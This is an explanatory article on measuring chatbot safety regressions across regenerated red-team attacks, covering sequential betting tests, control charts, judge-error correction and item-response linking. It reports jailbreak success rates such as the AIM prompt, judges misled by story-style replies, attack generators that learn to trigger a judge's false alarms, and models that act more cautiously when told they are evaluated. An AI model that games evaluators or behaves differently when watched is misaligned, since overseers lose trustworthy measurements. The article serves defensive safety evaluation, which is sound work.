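In the crossed comparison with 20 disagreements against B and 15 against A, the £1 shrinks to about 10p. When the split is 45 to 15, it grows to more than £2,500, and it would typically pass £20 after about 200 of the 500 prompts. If several prompts share a goal, the tosses aren't independent, so the gambler should bet once per goal.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test on this principle. An old and a new model answer the same stream of prompts, a scoring program rates the replies, and a small neural network learns from earlier ratings how to bet on the next ones. They removed the safety training from three small models in stages and tested for changes in how toxic the replies were. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected nearly 80% of even the slightest changes, and its false alarm rate stayed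 below 5%. An adjustable tolerance, like a non-inferiority margin, lets small changes pass. The prompts came from a fixed public collection, but the bets should also be fair with regenerated attacks, as long as both models receive the same ones.

Bhardwaj uses an older sequential test, which stops as soon as the results clearly favour one of two stated success rates. In trials with five models on three kinds of task, this reduced the number of runs by 78%. The reduction is largest when the true success rate is far from the limit.

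A monitor that runs for years will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians describe it by its *average run length*, the average number of checks before a false alarm. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) start a new £1 bet at every check, so that winnings after a late change don't have to make up for earlier losses. The method raises an alarm when the combined value of the bets reaches a set total. A total of £20 gives an average run length of at least about 20 checks, and in their experiments 30 earlier examples were enough to calibrate the method. But it compares new data with old data, so stronger attacks would set it off just as a weaker chatbot would. A team that regenerates its attacks should therefore give it the differences between two chatbot versions' results on the same attacks.

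The same applies to *control charts*, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models in this way, including their refusals and unsafe replies. One common chart, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own:

new sum = max(0, old sum + measured difference − allowance)

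Suppose the museum's team compares every release with version A on shared attacks, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The team sets the allowance at 0.9 points and the alarm threshold at 5.4. Four releases measure 2.5, 2.0, 2.8 and 2.4 points worse than A. None of these differences is significant alone, but the running sum rises through 1.6, 2.7, 4.6 and 6.1, so the fourth release triggers the alarm. By a standard approximation, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 120 releases and detects a lasting regression of 1.8 points after about six. Testing each release separately, with equally rare false alarms, would take about twelve releases to detect it.

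*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives 200 to 370 checks as a common target for the average run length, here the average number of checks between false alarms. For a team that releases monthly, that means one false alarm every 17 to 31 years, which is needlessly strict and delays real alarms. Strict limits make more sense for hourly checks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services every hour for over four months to see whether providers had changed them without notice. A 5% false-alarm rate per check would have produced more than 200 false alarms a day, so the study flagged a service only when the change was large both in absolute terms and relative to that service's usual variation. It found 37 suspected changes.

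### Where to set the alarm

A fixed limit on the raw success rate works badly with regenerated attacks. Under the assumptions above, version A, with a long-run rate of 12%, would exceed the 15% limit in Promptfoo's sample script about one month in four, even if the version itself didn't change. A version with a rate of 18% would pass about one run in four. If the team regenerated the attacks and tried again after each blocked release, that version would have a 58% chance of passing within three runs. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) warns that small risks of a wrong release accumulate in the same way when a system repeatedly checks its own output.

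Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore the real ones, so a threshold has to account for measurement noise. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested monitoring methods on ordinary tabular data that hadn't changed. With its usual fixed threshold, one popular method raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when each had 200.

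The release threshold should also reflect how much is lost from each kind of mistake. Under Kaur's rule, the team should release only if the likelihood ratio of regression to no regression is at most 1/(L × O), where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe version divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds, estimated before the test, that the version has regressed.

Suppose one in ten of the museum's new versions has a regression of 3 points and the others have none, so O is 1/9. If a missed regression is 20 times as bad as a blocked release, the likelihood ratio must be at most 9/20, or 0.45, for the team to release a version. For a measured difference of x points, the likelihood ratio is approximately exp[(3x − 4.5) / SE²]. The team can set this equal to 0.45 and solve for x to find the largest difference that allows a release.

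| Rule | Block if B is worse by more than | Safe versions blocked | Regressions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, one shared run | 4.0 points | 2% | 70% |
| Ordinary 5% significance, one shared run | 3.6 points | 2.5% | 63% |
| Missed regression 20 times as costly, one shared run | 0.6 points | 37% | 10% |
| Missed regression 20 times as costly, three shared runs | 1.2 points | 13% | 5% |

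A team that waits for ordinary significance is therefore acting as if a missed regression were only about 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary block. Few teams would choose that ratio for a serious harm. It is hard to estimate how bad each error is, but choosing a rough ratio is better than accepting 1.4 by default. The ratio can also differ between categories. Leaking a staff member's phone number is worse than giving away the quiz answer, so the limit for phone numbers should be lower.

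Setting the threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms isn't safe either. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested monitoring for medical risk models, found a threshold that produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but warns that a degraded model would keep scoring patients until the monitor raised an alarm. It recommends no default threshold, because the right one depends on a false alarm rate that the user must choose beforehand.

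The table also shows why more runs can be worthwhile, since two extra shared runs reduce both kinds of mistake. A team doesn't need them every time, though. Bhardwaj's tool returns "inconclusive" when a result neither passes nor fails. For example, if an agent must succeed 85% of the time and manages 45 of 50 tasks, its interval runs from 79% to 96%. That range includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive and more trials are needed. The museum's team could likewise release or block after one shared run when the result is clear, and generate further runs when it is close to the limit. A sequential test would keep the repeated checks from adding false alarms.

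## What if the judge has changed too?

The tests and thresholds so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct. But when a team reports that 60 of 500 attacks succeeded, it knows only that the judge flagged 60 replies. If the judge makes different mistakes in April than in March, the attack success rate can rise from 12% to 18% even though the chatbot is the same and the attacks are no stronger.

A model judge is a language model that receives the goal, the attack and the reply, and returns a verdict, typically 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Some model judges are ordinary chatbots with special instructions, and others are smaller models trained to recognise harmful replies.

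Developers usually check a judge against people's verdicts on a fixed set of replies, which shows how reliable it is on similar replies. But new attacks tend to produce new kinds of reply. A chatbot that receives a request inside a poem may answer in verse, and a judge that classified plain refusals correctly may misclassify the verse. If a team regenerates its attacks every month, the replies can become less and less like those used to check the judge.

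### How the judge's mistakes enter the rate

A judge can miss a real success or flag a failed attack. Write *a* for the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. A share *a* of the attacks succeeds, and the judge flags TPR of those. The other 1 − *a* fail, and the judge flags FPR of those. On average, then,

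measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose 75 of the invented team's 500 attacks succeed, a true rate of 15%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. On average it flags 67.5 of the 75 successes and 8.5 of the 425 failures. The measured rate is then 76 out of 500, or 15.2%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the FPR rises to 0.06, the judge flags 25.5 of the failures and the measured rate rises to 18.6%, with no change in the model or the attacks.

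False alarms matter more than misses here because most attacks fail. A four-point fall in the TPR would lower the measured rate by only 0.6 points, but a large enough rise in the FPR could explain the whole increase between March and April. If the true rate is 11.4% in both months, an FPR of 2% gives a measured rate of 12%, and an FPR of 8.8% gives 18%.

False alarms do far more damage when an attack gets many tries at each goal. Suppose a goal counts as achieved if the judge flags any of fifty replies. Even a judge with a false positive rate of 0.02 will then wrongly count 64% of the goals where every attempt failed, if its mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request. In one comparison, it ranked as the most successful attack by the judge's count but the least successful after a correction for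 false alarms.

### One judge, different mistakes

Using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge's mistakes are mostly misses on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

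They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's style of safe response for a harmful reply, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The museum's judge could make the same mistake with version B if B declines requests in a new style. B would then look worse than A on both the March and the April attacks, and a crossed comparison would wrongly indicate a safety regression.

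The style of a reply can matter even when its content doesn't change. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten replies almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the replies read like stories, the judge from HarmBench missed 36% of the harmful ones, compared with 12% before. Its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. By the formula, a true rate of 15% would come out as 32% with ordinary replies and 21.5% with stories. A team whose generator switched to storytelling attacks could record a ten-point improvement in safety that never happened. Llama Guard 3, another of the four judges tested, changed much less. (With 50 replies of each kind, one reply is worth two points.)

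*A Coin Flip for Safety* covers 6,642 human-labelled replies to actual attacks on four models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their performance varied with the combination of attack and target model, so how well a judge does on one attack poorly predicts how well it will do on the next.

That result is less bad for everyday testing than it sounds, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. They found just 1,437 of those replies harmful. (The paper's percentages appear to swap the two groups.) This selection leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and that judges probably recognise easily. The coin-toss result therefore applies to the doubtful cases, but an attack success rate near 12% depends heavily on those cases.

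### Changing nothing but the judge

Vulnerability scanners send a model a large library of attacks and report a success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied how much these rates depend on the judge. They tested one scanner, the open-source program Garak, running 25 of its attack categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini and collecting about 23,000 replies. They scored every reply twice, once with Garak's own judge for the category, usually a pattern-matching rule, and once with Grok 4.1 given general instructions.

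The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 1.3% of replies in the Continuation category and 97% in Misleading. To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 replies. On Misleading, Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, which looks more like the result of an opposite definition of success than of careless judging.

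According to the paper, success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. That range comes from the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it is the most the rate could have moved. The rate moves less when some mistakes raise it and others lower it.

In the proposed remedy, a team first runs two judges on the same replies and marks the categories where they often disagree. An independent model then checks those categories, and the team replaces a judge only where the alternative does better. Replacing 17 of Garak's judges gave the highest accuracy, 89.9%. Replacing all 22 was slightly less accurate and added about $5 to a scan that cost roughly $15. A team that replaces judges can't compare its new scores with its old ones until it rescores the old replies.

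Judges also change when their developers release new versions, and a newer judge is not always stricter, so evaluators can't adjust for an upgrade by assuming that it is. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades on an unchanged pool of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one, and the new Gemma judge was stricter on specially constructed examples but not clearly so on the wider pool. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific and sensible assessment of each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that strictness shifted in all five version updates it tested on student essays, again in varying directions. Neither study involved safety, but there is little reason to expect safety judges to change less between versions.

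One reply to these findings is that a change of judge rarely alters which models come out safest. Deniz and colleagues rescored their safety test with a second judge and found that the two rankings agreed closely (τ = 0.862). No model moved by more than two places, and they conclude that rankings don't depend on the evaluator. The formula shows how this can happen. If a judge has the same error rates on every model, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, a less safe model always gets a worse score. Take three invented models with true rates of 5%, 15% and 40%, and let the FPR rise from 0.02 to 0.06 as before:

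| True rate | Measured with the old judge | Measured with the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| 15% | 15.2% | 18.6% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 39.6% |

The models are still in the same order, yet the safest model's score has risen by more than half. A small regression is a change in a model's score, and a stable ranking can hide it when the judge changes, just as it can when the attacks change. The result from Deniz and colleagues is evidence against very uneven judge errors, which would have reordered the models more. But a shift of two places is enough to reverse the order of successive versions of one chatbot.

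### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can turn the formula round:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.186 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) gives back the true 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. To estimate TPR and FPR, people label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed as harmless, or the team can't tell how many harmful replies the judge misses.

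The corrected rate is less certain than the measured one, because TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. With n judged replies, and human labels on m₁ successes and m₀ failures, its standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/n + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

where *p* is the measured rate. Suppose people label 200 further replies, of which 30 turn out to be successes and 170 failures. The team then has several ways to estimate the rate:

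| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on 500 replies, uncorrected | 1.7 points, but 3.6 points too high on average |
| The same verdicts, corrected with the 200 labels | 2.9 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 2.5 points |
| PPI++, which combines labels and verdicts | 1.9 points |

With these invented numbers, the correction does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with real data when they tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbots. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. PPI++, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the average of the human labels and refines it with the judge's verdicts on the remaining replies, giving those verdicts less weight if the judge is poor.

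The simple correction stays valid when the true success rate changes, as long as TPR and FPR don't, so a team can keep using March's labels in later months, whereas PPI++ needs labels from the test it is correcting. But TPR and FPR may change when the attacks are regenerated. If the team corrects April's 18.6% with the old FPR of 0.02, it gets 18.9%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

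The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides every error by the difference between them. For the HarmBench judge on story-like replies, that difference is 0.50, which doubles the error. For ShieldGemma, another judge in the same experiment, the difference is 0.26, which nearly quadruples the error. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge flags 4% of replies and the estimated FPR is 6%, the formula gives −2.4%. This is most likely with well-defended models, where nearly everything the judge flags may be a false alarm.

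Sharing one set of error rates between two models is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a Mistral judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR minus FPR was 0.09), and the correction magnified the judge's error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

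So the team needs a labelled sample for each version, and for each type of attack that draws a different kind of reply. When successes are rare, this need not take much work. With the same 200 labels, people could read all 93 replies that the judge flagged in April and a random 107 of the other 407. That removes all the false alarms and leaves only the misses to estimate, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The labels have to be accurate, because mistakes by the human annotators carry over into the judge's estimated error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

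### Pinning, rescoring and second opinions

The easiest precaution is to *pin* the judge, which means using the same exact version, instructions and settings at every evaluation. As with the models that write attacks, a general model name isn't enough to identify the version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that even a pinned judge gives somewhat different results when rerun on the same material.

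The team will eventually want a better judge, or the provider will withdraw the old one. If the team has kept every reply, it can run the new judge on both the March and April replies. Suppose the March replies score 12% with the old judge and 15% with the new one, and the April replies score 18% with the new one. The change of judge then accounts for three points of the six-point rise, and the team still has to explain the other three. Rescoring requires no new attacks and no access to the chatbot. For an AI agent, the team also has to store its actions, since the final message may not show what it did.

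Before relying on the new judge, the team should check more than its average score. Zhang and Yang propose auditing about 200 verdicts and responding differently to each kind of change. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the team only needs to adjust the old scores. If it ranks the replies differently, the team has to rescore them, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

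A judge can also change without anyone's knowledge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests keeping a fixed set of replies with human labels and having the current judge rescore a few of them at regular intervals. The product under test can't affect stored replies, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels widens, the judge has changed. In experiments on helpfulness ratings, this method detected a silent switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

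Stored replies show only whether the judge grades old replies as it used to, which is a limitation when the attacks are regenerated. If April's attacks draw replies in verse and the unchanged judge misreads them, its verdicts on the stored replies will still look normal. Detecting the error requires new labels on April's replies.

A second judge helps decide which replies people should read, since a disagreement means that at least one judge is wrong. Agreement is much less informative, because both judges can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, and in the Garak experiment a majority vote of three model judges was slightly less accurate than the best of them alone. So people should also read some of the replies on which both judges agree. If the attack generator uses a judge's verdicts to improve its attacks,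 a different judge should do the final scoring, because the generator may have learned to trigger the first judge's false alarms.

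## What if the old model can no longer be run?

Running version A on the April attacks would answer most of the invented team's questions, but version A may be gone by April. If the museum built its chatbot on a commercial model, the provider can retire that model. The team can still send the March prompts to version B and compare the results with those it stored for A. But it can no longer find out how A would have done on the April prompts, and a release decision depends mostly on that result.

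A provider can also change a model and keep its name. The team then thinks it is running version A in April when it is actually running a different model, and in a crossed comparison it mistakes that model's results for A's.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

An early study of such changes compared two versions of each of the models behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They included 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer directly, and labelled the replies by hand. They also tried each question inside AIM, a public jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. These are the shares of questions that the models answered:

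| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, AIM jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, AIM jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Both versions received the same text, but AIM was the most popular entry in a large online collection of jailbreaks, so GPT-4 may have improved partly because it was patched against that one prompt.

Critics focused on the large drop in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers that the first version of the study reported. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. It reported that when 500 composite numbers were added, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability hadn't.

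Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own and still found a drop, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But the critics' composites were harder, because the critics had left out numbers with a factor below 30, and nearly all composites in the range have one. The March version may well have recognised that 16,450 isn't prime and still failed on the critics' numbers. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

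Chen and colleagues could run this comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept such snapshots for only a few months. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's replies to the same questions every day and every month. Records like these can show when a model changed, but they don't include replies to attacks written later.

### How exam boards compare different papers

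Exam boards also change their questions each time, because candidates remember old ones. A score of 60% on a hard exam may take more ability than 65% on an easy one. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains why this makes raw scores from different occasions incomparable, for both people and language models. *Test equating* puts two exams on one scale by using questions or test-takers they have in common.

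When two papers share questions, the board compares the two groups of candidates' scores on those questions to see how far the groups differ in ability. The rest of the difference in scores comes from the papers. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used shared pre-test questions to compare students who took AI-generated exams with students who took questions from standardised tests. When the same people sit both papers, the difference in their scores shows which paper is harder.

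When attacks are regenerated, the anchor set supplies the shared questions and the reference models are the shared test-takers. Models suit this role better than people. The exam study had to assume that each student's ability stayed constant, although students learn. A model whose weights the team has downloaded doesn't change between March and April. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) adds that every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible for human candidates.

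### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory* is the usual mathematics for this kind of linking. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that a model resists an attack:

P(resists) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- θ, the *ability*, is how well the model resists attacks in general.
- *b*, the *difficulty*, is the ability a model needs to resist this attack half the time, so a stronger attack has a higher *b*.
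- *a*, the *discrimination*, is how sharply the attack separates safer models from less safe ones.

Two attacks can be equally difficult but differ in *a*. If one model is one unit above that difficulty and another is one unit below, they resist 88% and 12% of the time when the attack's *a* is 2. They resist 62% and 38% of the time when it is 0.5, so the attack with the lower *a* gives much less information about which model is safer.

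*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the theory. A model with more ability must always have a better chance of success, a single ability must explain the results, and results on different items must be independent once that ability is known. If all three hold, ability estimates are comparable even when models faced different items.

This can solve the museum team's problem only if the two months share a model or some attacks. The formula depends only on the difference between θ and *b*, and *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that their absolute values therefore can't be identified. If version A faced only March's attacks and version B only April's, the formula, like the mixed-effects model, can't separate the change in the model from the change in the attacks.

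### Putting version B on the March scale

The simplest link sets *a* to 1 and treats each month's attack set as if it were a single attack. Suppose version A scored 12% in March and can no longer be run, but the team kept a reference model that also scored 12% in March and then 17% in April.

1. The log-odds of a successful attack on the reference model were ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.99 in March and ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59 in April. The April attacks are therefore 0.41 harder to resist.
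2. Version B's 18% in April is −1.52 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.41 gives −1.92.
3. Converting −1.92 back into a percentage gives about 12.8%.

On the March scale, B is therefore at 12.8% and A at 12%, a gap of 0.8 points. The crossed comparison, which required A to still be running, gave a gap of one point.

The calculation uses log-odds because a change in percentage points doesn't carry over from one model to another. For a weaker reference model, the same increase in difficulty would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%. Subtracting those ten points from B's 18% would give 8%, which is much too low. In log-odds, the weaker model's increase is also 0.41, which again gives 12.8% for B.

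The link is less precise than a direct comparison because it combines the sampling error from comparing B with the reference model in April and the reference model with A in March. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.2 points, like the paired one between A and B, the linked difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) includes this uncertainty by repeating the link for many plausible sets of item parameters. A team that treated the 0.41 as exact would be overconfident about every later comparison.

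### When the attacks are harder for only some models

The link is valid only if April's attacks are harder by 0.41 for every model. In the earlier case, April's forged staff messages work on version B but wouldn't have worked on version A. If they also work on the reference model, the link still puts B at 12.8%, and the team misses a regression of six points on current attacks because the reference model was a bad substitute for A.

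In educational testing, a question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is harder for one group than the group's ability would predict. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for DIF between families of language models. It estimates the effect for every question, keeps the questions with the smallest effects, and repeats this for three rounds while preserving the mix of question groups and difficulty levels. The museum's team could choose anchors for its link in a similar way. It should still keep the rejected attacks in the safety test, where they may reveal a new weakness.

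A single shift can also be wrong when no model has a peculiar weakness, because attack sets can differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones (their discrimination). Suppose March's attacks succeed 12% of the time against a strong model and 38% against a weak one. If April's attacks discriminate twice as sharply and are somewhat more difficult, the rate could fall to 8% for the strong model and rise to 65% for the weak one, so no single shift would fit both.

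A second or third reference model can reveal both problems. If one reference model goes from 12% to 17% and another from 40% to 50%, both have shifted by about 0.41 in log-odds. But if a third goes from 3% to 12%, its shift is 1.48, which would put version B at 4.7% on the March scale instead of 12.8%. When the estimates differ this much, the team shouldn't average them and report one number. While version A is still available, the team can prepare by running it and several candidate reference models on a few newly generated attack sets, then keeping the candidates whose rates rise and fall with A's.

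### What safety benchmarks have in common

The largest study of the question suggests that one ability is not enough to describe a model's safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter formula to the responses of 192 models on eight public safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

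Models that did well on HarmBench, by refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score well by answering harmless requests that look harmful. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but they belong to different factors and so measure partly different things. A team with anchors like AdvBench and new attacks like HarmBench would therefore be linking two different scales.

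Some of this structure may come from the judges, because the two benchmarks that define contextual harm are also the only two of the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by string matching. They say that the factor names summarise patterns and aren't necessarily validated concepts, and that the robust conclusion is that there are at least two factors.

They also used the most informative items to build three 25-item tests, which estimated the three abilities for models that hadn't been used to choose the items. The refusal strictness test had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, but 25 random items reached 0.90. Its typical error was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small enough to notice a badly damaged model during development but too large to detect a regression of three points. On several single benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the previous replies,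 were enough to recover the rankings.

At about the same time, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Adaptive selection cut the cost by at least 80% wherever a correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking could be reached. They judged success by rankings, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly used the error in the score, which is more relevant to regression testing.

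Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models whose raw scores are nearly perfect. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of this spread comes from the scale. Even without item response theory, a model that fails on 43 of 1,000 prompts and one that fails on only one are 3.8 apart in log-odds, and one more failure would lower the second model's log-odds considerably.

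### Checking whether a model has been swapped

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried three ways to detect unusual or changed behaviour in a model that the tester can access only through a provider's interface.

*Person-fit* needs only the items' difficulties and discriminations. It flags a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones, a pattern that can indicate cheating in human exams. To test it, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, person-fit flagged at least 90% of the runs in which a model became cautious on only some items, but just 35% of the runs in which it was cautious on all of them.

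*Ability shift* compares a model's performance on a 40-item test with its earlier ability. It detected 84% of the runs with caution throughout. Such a test could also distinguish 99.5% of pairs of different models on at least one benchmark.

The third method, the *response fingerprint*, compares new replies with stored ones item by item, so it can detect a swap between two equally safe models. The researchers collected new replies to 500 items from 16 model services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two other catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

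One service's results on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, changed on 33.6% of the items in two months. Repeated sampling suggested that about 2% would be normal, so the service's behaviour had almost certainly changed. But the median service's results varied on 25% of the items under repeated sampling, because the scoring program is sensitive to small differences in wording. A team that uses fingerprints therefore has to measure each model's normal variation first. These checks matter for linking because a reference model behind an interface can change too, and the team would then mistake that change for a change in the attacks. A model with downloaded weights is safer, provided the team also keeps the software that runs it.

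### New attacks have no difficulty yet

Both benchmark studies start with a fixed set of items that many models have already answered. A newly generated attack prompt has no known difficulty or discrimination, so reference models have to answer it before it can go on the scale.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, did this for several kinds of test, including a test of harmful requests. Nine reference models, none larger than 72 billion parameters, answered each of 500 candidate prompts 40 times. The researchers kept 293 prompts as anchors, gave each a difficulty, and set every discrimination to 1. A new model answers the anchors first. If it is safer or less safe than all nine reference models, a search program writes prompts that the new model resists about half the time. The nine reference models also answer these new prompts, which places them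 on the existing scale.

Adding 47 new prompts brought the ability estimates from the full anchor set and a shorter adaptive test closer together in some cases. The safest reference model had an ability of 1.05. Before the addition, the full anchor set put a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 3.60, and the adaptive test put it at 4.91. Afterward, the two estimates were 3.28 and 3.12. For another model, phi-4, the estimates were about as far apart as before.

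Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time to see how much the scale depends on which models are chosen. The difficulty of a typical harmful prompt changed by 0.12, and one prompt in twenty changed by more than 0.44, which is more than the difference between March and April in the invented example. The abilities of the removed models changed by at most 0.03, because errors in single prompts largely cancel out. An estimate of one attack's difficulty is therefore unreliable, but the average over a large set can be fairly stable.

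The strength of attacks tailored to one model is harder to estimate. For one of the nine reference models, a small DeepSeek model, the search found harmful prompts that the model resisted roughly half the time. After calibration on all nine, the formula predicted that it would resist them 83% of the time, apparently because the search had found weaknesses that the other models didn't share. The predictions for most of the nine were much closer to half. Still, a team that links adaptive attacks through reference models could misjudge how strong they are against its own chatbot.

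Researchers also disagree about whether the formula should give all items the same discrimination. Wang and colleagues do this because it makes difficulties easier to compare across groups of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and their tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. A team with only a few reference models may still have to assume equal discrimination, because it can't estimate 500 discriminations from three models' results.

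Calibrating 500 prompts in this way takes 180,000 replies. The museum's team needs far fewer if it only wants the average difficulty of April's set, as in the simple link. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) tries to predict results on new questions from their text, which could further reduce the number of replies needed for calibration. Relying on such predictions for attacks would be risky, because a program trained on old tricks may classify a new one as harmless.

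### Rating attackers and models together

Chess ratings offer another way to separate the two sides. Under the Elo system, a player's chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings, and each result updates both. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) applied this to a game in which people try to make a model output a particular forbidden word. Its formula can be written as

log-odds that the attacker wins = attacker's rating − model's rating − word's rating

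Plain Elo would treat every combination of model and word as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 50 words, that means 1,000 ratings, none of which shows whether the model or the word made the attack hard. The extended version rates models and words separately, so it needs only 70 ratings. In a safety test, an attack generator can replace the attacking model, and a goal can replace the word.

As with item response theory, the two months need a link, because two generators that never attacked the same model have no common basis for comparison. A reference model that both generators attacked provides that link. With the museum team's figures, this method puts the April generator 0.41 above the March one and version B 0.07 below version A, the same result as the log-odds link. Such overlaps can also span years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI,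 put many capability benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had been tested on different benchmarks.

Continuous updating raises an attacker's rating and lowers the model's after each unexpected win by the attacker. If attackers improve, an unchanged model's rating will therefore fall for a while, which looks just like a safety regression. Holding a reference model's rating fixed would reduce this error.

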